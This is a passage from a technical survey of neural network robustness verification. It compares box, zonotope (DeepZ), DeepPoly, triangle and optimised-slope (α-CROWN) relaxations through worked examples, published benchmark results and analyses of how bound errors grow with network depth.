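DeepPoly bounds a margin by backsubstitution, replacing each neuron with its linear bounds, layer by layer, until the expression depends only on the network's inputs. If an unstable neuron's ReLU(x) has a negative coefficient in the expression, a lower bound on the margin uses only the neuron's upper line, which is the same chord in DeepZ, both forms of DeepPoly and the triangle. If the coefficient is positive, the bound uses only the lower line. The area includes the gaps on both sides of the ReLU graph, but each use of the neuron involves only one of them.

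The other terms of the margin also depend on the network's inputs, and they may rise or fall together with x. In the simplest case, after division by the coefficient, the part of the margin that varies is

ReLU(x) − s·x, with s between 0 and 1.

This equals (1 − s)x for positive x and −s·x for negative x. Neither is ever negative, so the exact minimum is 0, at x = 0. A lower line of slope λ replaces the expression by (λ − s)x, whose minimum over [l, u] is

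- (λ − s)l if λ ≥ s,
- (λ − s)u if λ ≤ s.

Both are negative unless λ = s. The bound is exact only if the lower line's slope matches the slope that the rest of the network subtracts.

On the range [−1, 2], the areas and lower bounds are as follows.

| Relaxation | Lower slope | Area | s = 0 | s = 1/2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 6 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| DeepPoly-0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
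| DeepZ | 2/3 | 2 | −2/3 | −1/6 | −2/3 |
| DeepPoly-1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The triangle is always exact, but the best of the other four sets changes in every column. DeepPoly-1 has the smallest area of the four but gives the worst bound at s = 0, where the box is exact despite having four times the area. Over the whole interval, the two sets with slope 0 are best for s below 2/9, DeepZ is best between 2/9 and 7/9, and DeepPoly-1 is best above 7/9.

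The area rules do have a justification. Suppose a verifier knew nothing about s and treated every value in [0, 1] as equally likely. The average amount by which the bound falls short would be

−lλ²/2 + u(1 − λ)²/2,

and this is smallest at λ = u/(u − l), the DeepZ slope. The same slope also minimises the worst shortfall over all s. If only the slopes 0 and 1 are allowed, the averages are u/2 and −l/2, so the better choice switches at u = −l, exactly as in DeepPoly. The area rules are therefore good guesses for someone who has not looked at the rest of the network. A verifier has all the weights, though, and doesn't need to guess.

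### The exact output range and a sigmoid counterexample

For the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped activation function, Singh and colleagues minimise the area only among parallelograms whose outputs range exactly from σ(l) to σ(u). The lower edge must then start at (l, σ(l)) and the upper edge must end at (u, σ(u)). The largest sound slope, which is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, gives the least area under this condition. This slope is positive because the sigmoid rises everywhere, so the zonotope keeps part of the relation between input and output.

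For an unstable ReLU, the same condition would remove any relation between the output and x. A lower edge that starts at (l, 0) has to stay below the flat part of the graph, so its slope cannot be positive. That leaves only the box rule, so DeepZ does not keep the exact range for ReLUs.

Keeping the exact range can matter more than having a small area. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show this in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, using a network with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons. The neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so each has the input range [−2, 2]. The task is to prove that the difference between two class scores is always positive.

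The lines that enclose the least area have slope 0.204 and are 0.055 apart. They bound the difference to [−0.079, 6.073], which doesn't prove robustness because it includes negative values. Zhang and colleagues instead use the tangents to the curve at the two ends of the range. These lines enclose about six times the area, but they bound the difference to [0.177, 5.817], which proves robustness. On this symmetric range, the tangents are also the edges of DeepZ's sigmoid parallelogram.

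The published lines and ranges imply that one sigmoid enters the difference with weight 7 and the other with weight −1. The difference is largest where the neuron with weight 7 has input 2, the end of its range, and the other neuron has input 0, the midpoint of its range. Minimizing the area minimizes the gap at the midpoint, which is right for the neuron with weight −1. For the neuron with weight 7, only the line's height at input 2 matters. The tangent has the exact value there, 0.881, while the smallest-area line reaches 0.935. The network multiplies this error by 7, which makes the bound from the smaller set looser.

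The best result comes from using the tangents for the heavily weighted neuron and the smallest-area lines for the other. This gives a range of [0.307, 5.693], close to the exact range of about [0.334, 5.666]. Zhang and colleagues found this combination by optimising the output bound; applying either criterion to both neurons would not have produced it.

### Which criterion wins on trained networks

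Zhang and colleagues also compared three verifiers for sigmoid networks. VeriNet minimises the area between its bounding lines, DeepCert uses a different rule in some cases, and RobustVerifier uses an older rule. The researchers computed the largest radius ε that each verifier could certify for 100 images on each of 20 networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. VeriNet's average radius was larger than DeepCert's on 13 networks and smaller on the other 7.

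VeriNet and DeepCert never differed by more than about 3% in this test, and the printed averages have only four decimal places, so some of the wins mean little. Xiao and colleagues report larger differences on their six-layer convolutional networks for MNIST, where DeepCert was ahead in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 19%. On their networks with four or five layers, VeriNet was usually very slightly ahead.

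This pattern is consistent with the theory of Xiao and colleagues, who prove that the advantage of minimal-area lines carries through one layer of propagation but do not claim that it holds for a whole network. Results on three small networks are not enough to show that depth itself favours DeepCert, but they do show that a relaxation with a smaller area can perform meaningfully worse than one with a larger area.

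Zhang and colleagues followed the ranges of individual neurons through two networks with five hidden layers. On the network where VeriNet certified the larger radius, its ranges became narrower than DeepCert's from layer to layer. On the network where DeepCert did better, DeepCert's ranges became narrower instead. The widths of the ranges passed on to later layers therefore predicted which method did better, while the areas at single neurons did not.

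The area rule has another problem, because the verifier computes the area over an overestimate of the neuron's true range. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the tightest line for the computed range may be loose on the true range. For a ReLU, the rule can choose the wrong slope. If the true range is [−1, 0.8] and the computed range is [−1, 1.2], DeepPoly takes slope 1, although slope 0 encloses less area over the true range.

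Wu and colleagues estimate a second, smaller range by sampling inputs or by gradient descent. They use the large range to keep the lines sound and the small one to choose among sound lines. On 84 networks with S-shaped activation functions, this improved the verification result by up to 71.22% over earlier methods. Part of the problem in those methods was the area criterion, and part was the ranges over which they applied it.

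### The volume of the whole zonotope

Since a zonotope describes all the neurons of a layer together, one might minimise its volume instead of minimising a separate area for each neuron. Singh and colleagues considered this for DeepZ and rejected it because it requires too much computation and the resulting rule cannot treat neurons one at a time.

The volume takes a lot of computation because its formula adds up one determinant for every way of choosing as many noise symbols as there are dimensions. A layer of 20 neurons with 40 symbols has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ of these determinants. Each determinant mixes the coefficients of different neurons, so the best slope for one neuron depends on the slopes of the others. DeepZ's formula takes time proportional to the number of symbols, and processors can apply it to different neurons in parallel.

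Volume is also unlikely to be a better guide. A zonotope with fewer noise symbols than dimensions is flat and has volume 0, whatever slopes the verifier chooses. Even when the volume is positive, it doesn't measure how far the set extends in a particular direction. A long, thin set can have a small volume and still extend far in the direction that determines whether the margin is positive.

### Tightness of the whole network

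Zhang and colleagues propose judging the lines by their effect on the output. They call a linear approximation network-wise tightest if no other gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any network output over the input region.

By this definition, a tighter approximation always gives a verification result at least as good, so the difficulty lies in finding the best lines, which also differ from one bound to the next. If a network has the outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x, the lower bound on the first needs slope 0 and the lower bound on the second needs slope 1. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes the usual solution, which is to optimise the lower and upper output bounds separately, each with its own slopes.

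With one hidden layer, the best ReLU slopes are easy to find. At any fixed input, the lower bound is linear in the slopes, so its minimum over inputs is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. With more hidden layers, slopes from different layers multiply each other and also change the input ranges of later neurons. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fastened CROWN* that the problem is then generally non-convex.

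Zhang and colleagues identify one class of deep networks where a rule for single neurons is enough. Each input must push all first-layer neurons in the same direction, and all later weights must be non-negative. Every neuron then reaches its extremes at the same two corners of the input region. Only the heights of the bounding lines at the ends of each neuron's input range matter, so lines that keep the exact output range are best. On such networks, their tool NeWise certified radii up to 251.28% larger than earlier tools did. For ReLU networks of this kind, plain box analysis already gives the exact range of each output. But few trained networks have such weights, and Xiao and colleagues found that NeWise loses its advantage on other networks.

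### Optimising the slopes for the final bound

For ordinary networks, the practical answer is to search for lower slopes that raise the final bound. Lyu and colleagues did this in FROWN, which improves CROWN, the analysis mathematically identical to DeepPoly. Tighter lines give tighter bounds if the analysis uses the same lines for a neuron in every calculation, but Lyu and colleagues observed that they may not otherwise. This rule doesn't help choose the lower line for an unstable ReLU, because the candidates all cross at the origin and none is tighter than another everywhere.

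FROWN can use different lines for each bound it computes. Lyu and colleagues compared it with CROWN and with a linear program that keeps several lines per neuron, which for a ReLU is the triangle relaxation. The table shows some of their average certified radii when the change in each input coordinate is limited, and the time per image on one processor.

| Network (layers × neurons) | CROWN | FROWN | Linear program | FROWN time | Linear program time |
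|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor diagnosis, 4 × 20, ReLU | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 0.2269 | 0.35 s | 0.96 s |
| Motor diagnosis, 12 × 20, ReLU | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.39 s | 9.46 s |
| Motor diagnosis, 12 × 20, sigmoid | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.71 s | 152.91 s |
| MNIST, 20 × 20, ReLU | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43.31 s | 199.40 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 100, ReLU | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10.42 s | 446.07 s |

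The largest gain, 93%, was on a sigmoid network. Gains on the ReLU networks in the table ranged from 6 to 31%. They were smaller still on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, and in one case the average radius fell by 0.6%. Gradient search therefore does not guarantee an improvement over a good fixed rule.

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed for graphics processors, made this kind of search standard. The α's are the lower slopes. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, set out the algorithm in a form close to this:

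1. Compute an input range for every neuron with box analysis.
2. Give each unstable ReLU a starting slope between 0 and 1.
3. Backsubstitute to the inputs, layer by layer, to get new ranges and a bound on the output.
4. Compute how the output bound changes with each slope, and move the slopes in the direction that improves it. Return any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearer end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, or stop as soon as the bound proves the property.

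DeepPoly corresponds to zero rounds of optimisation, with starting slopes of 0 or 1. Every slope in [0, 1] is sound, so the verifier can stop after any round and still have a valid bound, though a poor local optimum makes that bound less precise.

The small network from the beginning, with margin −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5 over a square of inputs, shows the search at work. Its only unstable neuron has the range [−0.7, 0.5]. With lower slope λ, backsubstitution gives

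(2λ − 1)x₁ − (2λ + 1)x₂ + 1.5,

whose minimum over the square is 0.2 − 0.2λ for λ up to 1/2 and 0.8 − 1.4λ beyond that. Starting from λ = 1, the bound is −0.6 and proves nothing. The derivative is −1.4, so a step of size 0.25 lowers λ to 0.65 and raises the bound to −0.11. A second step gives λ = 0.3 and a bound of 0.14, which certifies the network. Further steps take λ to 0 and the bound to the exact minimum, 0.2. Here DeepPoly's area rule would have chosen slope 0 at once, since 0.5 is less than 0.7.

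Xu and colleagues explain that if the input ranges of the neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with the triangle relaxation, because the slopes correspond to the variables of its dual problem. A single lower line per neuron can therefore give as tight a bound as the triangle if the verifier can choose the line for the bound it is computing. If the verifier also optimises the ranges of the intermediate neurons, it can get a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps those ranges fixed. In a complete verifier that splits hard problems into smaller ones, the method was about 30 times as fast as a basic version with linear programs.

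Each round of optimisation requires a full backward pass, and sometimes it brings no benefit. Le and colleagues verified a network that reconstructs images from radio signals, and DeepPoly and α-CROWN certified the same 211 cases, in about 0.10 and 0.11 seconds per query respectively. The first pass had already met every threshold that α-CROWN could meet. Box analysis certified none of the cases.

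Elsewhere the extra rounds do help. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) reports that 20 gradient steps per bound significantly increased the number of verified properties, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a property is either certified or not, so a small improvement near the threshold can decide the outcome.

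α-CROWN is also the basis of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international competition for neural network verification every year from 2021 to 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists it among the entrants again, still with slopes that it optimises by gradient ascent. The slopes are only part of its success. The verifier also splits a problem into cases, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it processes tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. The β's are multipliers that bring the conditions of each case into the bound. When the developers switched the two kinds of optimisation on and off in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), using both worked best, but optimising β made more difference than optimising α.

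Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish functional loss, which comes from the lines, from geometric loss, which comes from the set of inputs over which the lines must be valid. α-CROWN draws its lines over a box of neuron inputs. For any weighted sum of the ReLUs in a layer, some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum over that box, so there is no functional loss. Even these slopes leave some geometric loss, because the box usually contains combinations of inputs that the network cannot produce.

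This geometric loss is severe when the perturbation has a limited Euclidean length, because the corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues replace the box with a closer description of the reachable inputs, then optimise the slopes and offsets of the lines for that description. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

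## How the differences play out over several layers

Each layer of a ReLU network has an affine step and a ReLU step. Box analysis loses precision only at the affine steps, while zonotope analysis loses it only at unstable neurons in the ReLU steps. Later layers can then cancel, shrink or multiply each loss.

### Where each analysis loses precision

Applying ReLU to every coordinate of a box gives exactly another box, with the range [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)] in each coordinate, so box analysis loses no precision at the ReLU step. An affine step turns the box into a slanted shape, which box analysis must enclose in a larger box. This is why the box bound on ReLU(x) − x was loose in the earlier example, although the range for ReLU(x) was exact.

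An affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write a zonotope as a centre v and a matrix M of noise-symbol coefficients. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into Wv + b and WM. The analysis loses precision at each unstable ReLU, where it adds a new noise symbol. The real error depends on the neuron's input, but the new symbol varies independently of everything else, so the zonotope includes combinations of values that never occur.

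DeepPoly is like the zonotope in this respect. It represents each affine step as an equality, and Singh and colleagues point out that its ReLU transformer loses precision only at unstable neurons.

### One network worked by hand

The following network is adapted from the paper that introduced DeepPoly. It is the one that showed the effect of DeepPoly's tie-break, with a different constant at the end. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and it computes

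- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
- r = a + b,
- m = ReLU(r) + 0.5.

The value of r is the largest of 0, x₁ + |x₂| and 2x₁, so its exact range is [0, 2]. Since r is never negative, the second ReLU is stable and changes nothing, and m lies in [0.5, 2.5].

Box analysis finds the exact range [0, 2] for both a and b, then adds the two ranges and gets [0, 4] for r. But a reaches 2 only at x₂ = 1 and b only at x₂ = −1, so they are never both 2. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu et al., 2022) uses the same sum to show how interval arithmetic loses this dependency. Box analysis's final range for m is [0.5, 4.5].

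For DeepZ, write x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Both first-layer ReLUs have the input range [−2, 2], which gives slope λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5:

- a = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃,
- b = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄,
- r = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The symbol ε₂ cancels in r, as x₂ should, and this brings the upper bound down from 4 to 3. The two error symbols don't cancel, and they help push the lower bound down to −1. DeepZ therefore treats the second ReLU as unstable, with range [−1, 3], λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. The result is

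m = 1.625 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.375ε₃ + 0.375ε₄ + 0.375ε₅,

whose range is [−0.25, 3.5].

| Quantity | Exact | Box | DeepZ | DeepPoly-0 | DeepPoly-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| r | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [−2, 3] |
| m | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 4.5] | [−0.25, 3.5] | [0.5, 3.5] | [−1.5, 3.5] |

The box proves that m is always positive, and DeepZ proves that m stays below 4, but neither proves both. DeepPoly-0 proves both bounds. DeepPoly-1, which has the same area as DeepPoly-0 in the first layer, proves only that m stays below 4.

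DeepZ fails to prove that m is positive because its form for r reaches −1. If DeepZ only marked the second ReLU as stable, it would copy the form of r unchanged, and m would reach −0.5. To prove that m is positive, it would also have to keep the interval bound r ≥ 0, for instance by intersecting the box and zonotope ranges, which gives [0.5, 3.5] for m.

The needless parallelogram also introduces a separate error. In the real network, ReLU(r) − r is always 0, but the DeepZ forms give it the range [−0.75, 1]. A later layer that subtracts one term from the other would carry this error forward.

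### Forward propagation and backsubstitution

Box and zonotope analyses propagate forwards. They compute an enclosing set for one layer, use it to compute the set for the next, and never need to look back. DeepPoly also visits the layers in order, but it uses backsubstitution to find the range of every neuron, not only the bound on the final margin. An upper bound takes the upper line of each neuron with a positive weight and the lower line of each neuron with a negative one. For r, both weights are positive, so both lines are chords:

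r ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels before numeric bounds are substituted for it. Box analysis substitutes bounds one layer earlier, at a and b, so x₂ cannot cancel.

Terms can also cancel at intermediate neurons. In the original version of the network, the second layer has another neuron, q = ReLU(a − b), and the two class scores are ReLU(r) + q + 1 and q. DeepPoly's separate ranges for the scores are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which allow a difference as low as −1. If the verifier backsubstitutes the difference itself, q cancels in the first step, even though q is unstable and its bounds are loose. The difference then has the range [1, 4], which proves that the first score is always higher. Carrying linear bounds forwards to each score and then subtracting them would not prove this, because the first score's lower bound uses the lower bound on q while the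 second score's upper bound uses the upper bound on q, and these don't cancel.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* likewise attributes the advantage over box analysis to the linear dependencies that a backward pass preserves. But zonotopes preserve linear dependencies in a forward pass, so direction alone does not determine precision. When the upper and lower lines at a neuron are parallel, the sign of the weight affects only the constant, and forward propagation of the affine form gives the same bounds as backsubstitution. DeepPoly's two lines usually have different slopes, so the choice between them has to wait until the neuron's final weight is known.

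This is consistent with an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who compared DeepZ with Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier that backsubstitutes through the same parallelograms. On a small network for handwritten digits, the two had the same precision, and DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast.

Backsubstitution is slow because DeepPoly repeats it for every neuron. In a network with L layers of at most n neurons, it takes time on the order of n²L for one neuron and about n³L² for all of them. *Backpropagation*, the backward pass that computes gradients in training, usually starts only from the last layer, which is small. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) gives this as one reason why DeepPoly's backward passes need more time and memory. DeepZ can take time of the same order if every neuron is unstable, since each unstable neuron adds a symbol that DeepZ must track through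 all later layers. Stable neurons add none, so DeepZ slows down as the perturbation radius grows and more neurons become unstable.

### Why backsubstitution is still inexact

DeepPoly's upper bound on r is 3, although the true maximum is 2. Each chord is the tightest linear upper bound for its own ReLU, but it touches the ReLU's graph only at the two ends of that ReLU's input range. Those ends are reached at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input square for a and at the other two corners for b, so no input makes both chords exact.

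Zelazny and colleagues call a bound detached if it never touches the function. The bound x₁ + 2 exceeds r by 2 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), which is never less than 1. Subtracting 1 therefore leaves a valid bound, x₁ + 1, whose maximum over the square is the exact value 2. Their tool, DeepMIP, looks for such gaps during backsubstitution, measures them with an external mixed-integer programming solver, and moves the bound closer to the function. The solver calls make the analysis more precise but add computation.

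How far back to substitute also matters. Going further can help even though every substitution replaces an expression with a looser one. Zelazny and colleagues explain that the looser expression may be over variables whose joint range is known more exactly. For example, the inputs fill a box, but a and b do not.

The exchange can improve one end of a range and worsen the other. Suppose the verifier uses DeepZ's parallel lines for a and b. Substituting all the way back to the inputs gives x₁ ≤ r ≤ x₁ + 2, so r lies in [−1, 3]. Stopping at a and b and using their exact ranges gives [0, 4]. The full substitution therefore tightens the upper bound from 4 to 3 but loosens the lower bound from 0 to −1.

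Both ranges are valid, so a verifier can keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. *BernBRS* (2026), a tool for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, does this at every layer that the substitution reaches. The DeepPoly paper describes stopping early mainly as a way to save time. The user can choose which layer to stop at, or do the full substitution for only some neurons.

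### A smaller input region can give a worse bound

Shrinking the input region never loosens the bounds that box analysis computes. The box ReLU rule maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which cannot widen when [l, u] shrinks, and the affine rule behaves the same way. DeepZ and DeepPoly can produce looser bounds on a smaller region, because the slopes they choose depend on l and u.

In DeepZ, the parallelogram for a smaller input range can extend below the one for a larger range. On [−1, 1], the lower edge has slope 1/2 and height −0.25 at x = −0.5. On [−0.5, 1], it has slope 2/3 and height −1/3 at the same point.

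The neuron's own output range does get narrower, from [−0.5, 1] to [−1/3, 1]. The harm appears when the rest of the network subtracts a multiple of x. Take the margin

ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.05,

whose true minimum is 0.05. On [−1, 1], the lower edge has slope 1/2, which cancels the subtracted term, and DeepZ gets the exact minimum. On [−0.5, 1], its bound is 0.05 − 1/12, or about −0.03. DeepZ certifies the larger region and returns "unknown" on a part of it.

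DeepPoly's relaxation changes abruptly because the area rule allows only two slopes. On [−1, 0.9], the slope is 0 and the output's lower bound is 0. Narrowing the input to [−0.8, 0.9] switches the slope to 1 and drops the lower bound to −0.8, so even the single neuron's output range becomes wider.

The worked network is at such a switch on the full square, where DeepPoly takes slope 0 at both first-layer neurons by the tie-break and proves m ≥ 0.5. Raising the lower limit of x₁ from −1 to −0.9 removes 5% of the inputs. Both neurons then have the input range [−1.9, 2], and the area rule gives slope 1 for both. As with DeepPoly-1 on the full square, the lower bound on r is then negative. The lower bound on m falls to −1.3, so the proof fails.

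*PREMAP* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly splits a network's inputs or neurons into cases, and includes an argument that narrower neuron ranges give tighter linear bounds. This is true as long as the lower slope stays the same. The chord of the narrower range then lies on or below the old chord throughout that range, the lower line is unchanged, and the improvement carries through the later layers by induction. DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 are therefore monotone in this sense because they fix the slope for the whole network, while DeepPoly with its area rule is not, because narrowing a range can change the slope.

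A bound that holds on a region also holds on every part of it. So when a verifier splits its input region, it can keep the old bound for any part where the new one is worse.

### How box errors grow with depth

Rotation shows how a box can grow over repeated affine steps. If the square [−1, 1]² is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest box around it has half-width √2. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a half-width of 2, although the original square, now rotated by 90 degrees, would fit its original box exactly. After eight steps, the square is back where it started, but the computed box has half-width 16.

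In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) call this the wrapping effect, a term from interval methods for dynamical systems. They analyse random n-dimensional orthogonal maps, which preserve lengths as rotations do. For large n, the exact box around the image of [−1, 1]ⁿ has a half-width of about √(2n/π), however many maps are applied. Box analysis multiplies the half-width by that factor at every layer, so it reaches about (√(2n/π))^k after k layers. With n = 100 and five layers, the exact half-width is about 8, while box analysis gives about 32,000. The calculation includes no ReLUs, so a zonotope would give the exact ranges.

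A formula by Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, shows where the excess comes from. For a purely linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and input radius ε, the output radii are

- exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε,
- box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε,

where the bars mean the absolute value of every entry. The exact calculation multiplies first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. Box analysis takes absolute values first, and after that nothing cancels.

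With two layers, the box and exact radii agree for every input box only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. The worked network fails this condition even without its ReLUs. The input x₁ reaches r through a and b with products 1 and 1, but x₂ reaches it with products 1 and −1. Without the ReLUs, the exact radius of r would be 2 + 0 = 2, and the box radius would be 2 + 2 = 4.

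Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the box radius. For a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights and d neurons in the middle, the expected exact radius divided by the expected box radius is close to √(π/(2d)). At d = 500 this is about 0.056, so the box is roughly 18 times too wide. For L layers, with every hidden layer at least d neurons wide, the ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. The box therefore gets looser polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, it is more than 5,000 times too wide.

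These theorems concern random linear networks. Adding the ReLU multiplies the two-layer ratio by about √2, and Mao and colleagues measured the same polynomial and exponential trends on untrained ReLU networks. Training can change the tightness greatly. For one small convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation radius of 2/255, the tightness was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after training on box bounds. In networks trained on box bounds, the tightness fell with depth up to seven layers and then rose.

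### How zonotope errors grow with depth

Zonotopes avoid wrapping at affine steps, but each unstable ReLU adds its own error. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, bounds the combined effect of these errors. Let h be the height of the parallelogram at an unstable neuron, which for DeepZ is −ul/(u − l). Let w be the total weight with which this neuron enters the output, once later ReLUs have been replaced by their slopes. Then each end of the output's computed range differs from the exact value by at most the sum of |w|·h over all unstable neurons.

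This is because using parallel lines at every neuron makes the output's lower and upper linear bounds parallel too, and the sum is the distance between them. The network's output lies between these bounds.

In the worked network, a and b have parallelograms of height 1 and enter m with weight 0.75 each, because of the slope at the second ReLU. That ReLU has a parallelogram of height 0.75 and weight 1. The sum is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.25, and the linear bounds are

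0.75x₁ + 0.5 ≤ m ≤ 0.75x₁ + 2.75.

The actual errors are 0.75 at the lower end and 1 at the upper end, so Tang's guarantee is loose here by a factor of more than two.

The zonotope analysis takes the absolute value later than the box formula does, after combining all the paths from a neuron to the output with their signs. Errors from different neurons still add up, because their noise symbols are independent.

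Depth also has an indirect effect, because a parallelogram's height depends on the computed range [l, u], which already includes the errors of earlier layers. Doubling both limits doubles the height. An early error can also create a parallelogram where none is needed, as it did at the second ReLU of the worked network. Tang's results for deep ReLU networks leave out this feedback because their ranges come from box analysis.

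For those results, Tang considers networks with no biases in which every layer has d neurons and every weight equals 1/d^p. All neurons in a layer have the same value, so the network behaves like a chain with one neuron per layer, in which a ReLU is followed by repeated multiplication by w = d^(1−p). If the first ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], its parallelogram allows outputs down to −0.5. Box analysis shows that the real outputs are never negative, so all later neurons are stable and multiply the error by w. After k more layers, the lower bound is −w^k/2, while the true minimum is 0.

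Tang describes this as a phase transition. The error vanishes with depth if p is greater than 1 and grows without limit if p is less than 1. With 100 neurons per layer, p = 1.5 divides the error by 10 at each layer and p = 0.5 multiplies it by 10. But the true output range, [0, w^k], scales in the same way, so the error is always half the width of that range. Only the absolute error changes, which matters when the specification compares the output with a fixed threshold.

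If DeepZ computes its own ranges instead of taking them from the box, the relative error in this chain shrinks with depth. The range is [−1/2, 1] times the true maximum after the first ReLU, [−1/3, 1] after the second, [−1/4, 1] after the third, and so on. The analysis wrongly treats each later ReLU as unstable, and the relaxation's slope of less than 1 shrinks the negative part of the range. So a zonotope's relative error does not grow with depth on every network, even when the analysis keeps adding parallelograms.

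The chain also shows how much the bound can depend on where backsubstitution stops. With w greater than 1 and ranges from box analysis, going all the way back to the input gives a lower bound of −w^k/2, while stopping just after the first ReLU, where the box range is exact, gives 0. Tang proves that partial substitution can give a tighter bound than full substitution by an arbitrarily large amount. The algorithm in the same paper lets the user choose how many layers to go back from each layer, and it intersects each new range with the existing one.

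## Relaxations that do dominate, their cost and their limits

Most pairs of relaxations that need little computation are incomparable, but a few orderings hold on every network and every input region. Box analysis is the least precise in these orderings, and multi-neuron relaxations are the most precise. Each step up in precision takes more computation, and none of these relaxations gives exact bounds on every network.

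### The proven orderings

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that dominance has been proven for only a few pairs of relaxations. For most other pairs, there are only consistent experimental results. Their example of a proven pair is HBox, which dominates box analysis. The two treat unstable neurons alike, but HBox is exact at affine layers and at neurons whose input is always positive, where box analysis keeps only an interval. The range that HBox computes for a neuron is therefore never wider than what interval arithmetic would compute from the HBox ranges one layer earlier. Since interval arithmetic never gives a wider result for narrower inputs, the HBox ranges stay inside the box ranges throughout the network.

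The same argument works for DeepPoly-0, whose set at an unstable ReLU lies inside the box. DeepPoly-0 also dominates HBox. They differ only in the upper bound at unstable neurons, where HBox uses the constant u and DeepPoly-0 uses the chord. The chord never exceeds u, and it keeps a dependence on earlier neurons that can cancel later.

The triangle lies inside every other convex relaxation of a single ReLU's graph, and narrowing the neuron's input range can only shrink it. An analysis that uses the triangle everywhere, including to compute the intermediate ranges, therefore dominates the box, DeepZ and every form of DeepPoly. As mentioned earlier, a verifier that optimises the intermediate ranges can beat a linear program that keeps them fixed.

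Multi-neuron relaxations keep all the constraints of the triangle and add constraints that involve several ReLUs of a layer, so they dominate the triangle.

Dominance guarantees only that the bounds are no worse. In the network worked by hand earlier, the output m never exceeds 2.5. Box analysis and HBox both give an upper bound of 4.5, because the unstable neurons come first and HBox discards their dependence on the inputs. DeepPoly-0 and the triangle relaxation both give 3.5, and a joint relaxation of the two first-layer neurons gives 2.5.

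### What each step up costs

Box analysis takes the least computation. HBox adds noise symbols, and DeepPoly-0 adds a backward pass for each neuron. The triangle relaxation takes much more computation because it has a second linear lower bound.

To see why, take r = a + b from the worked network, with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). In a lower bound on r, backsubstitution can replace each of a and b either by 0 or by its input. This gives four lower bounds:

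0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁.

Together they are exact, since the largest of the four equals r at every input. But a verifier that keeps all four must carry them into the next layer. If every neuron's input has N lower bounds, its output has N + 1, because y ≥ 0 is added. A later neuron that sums m such outputs has (N + 1)^m lower bounds. Starting from one bound, m = 2 gives 4, 25 and 676 bounds after one, two and three layers, while m = 10 gives 1,024 after one layer and about 10³⁰ after two.

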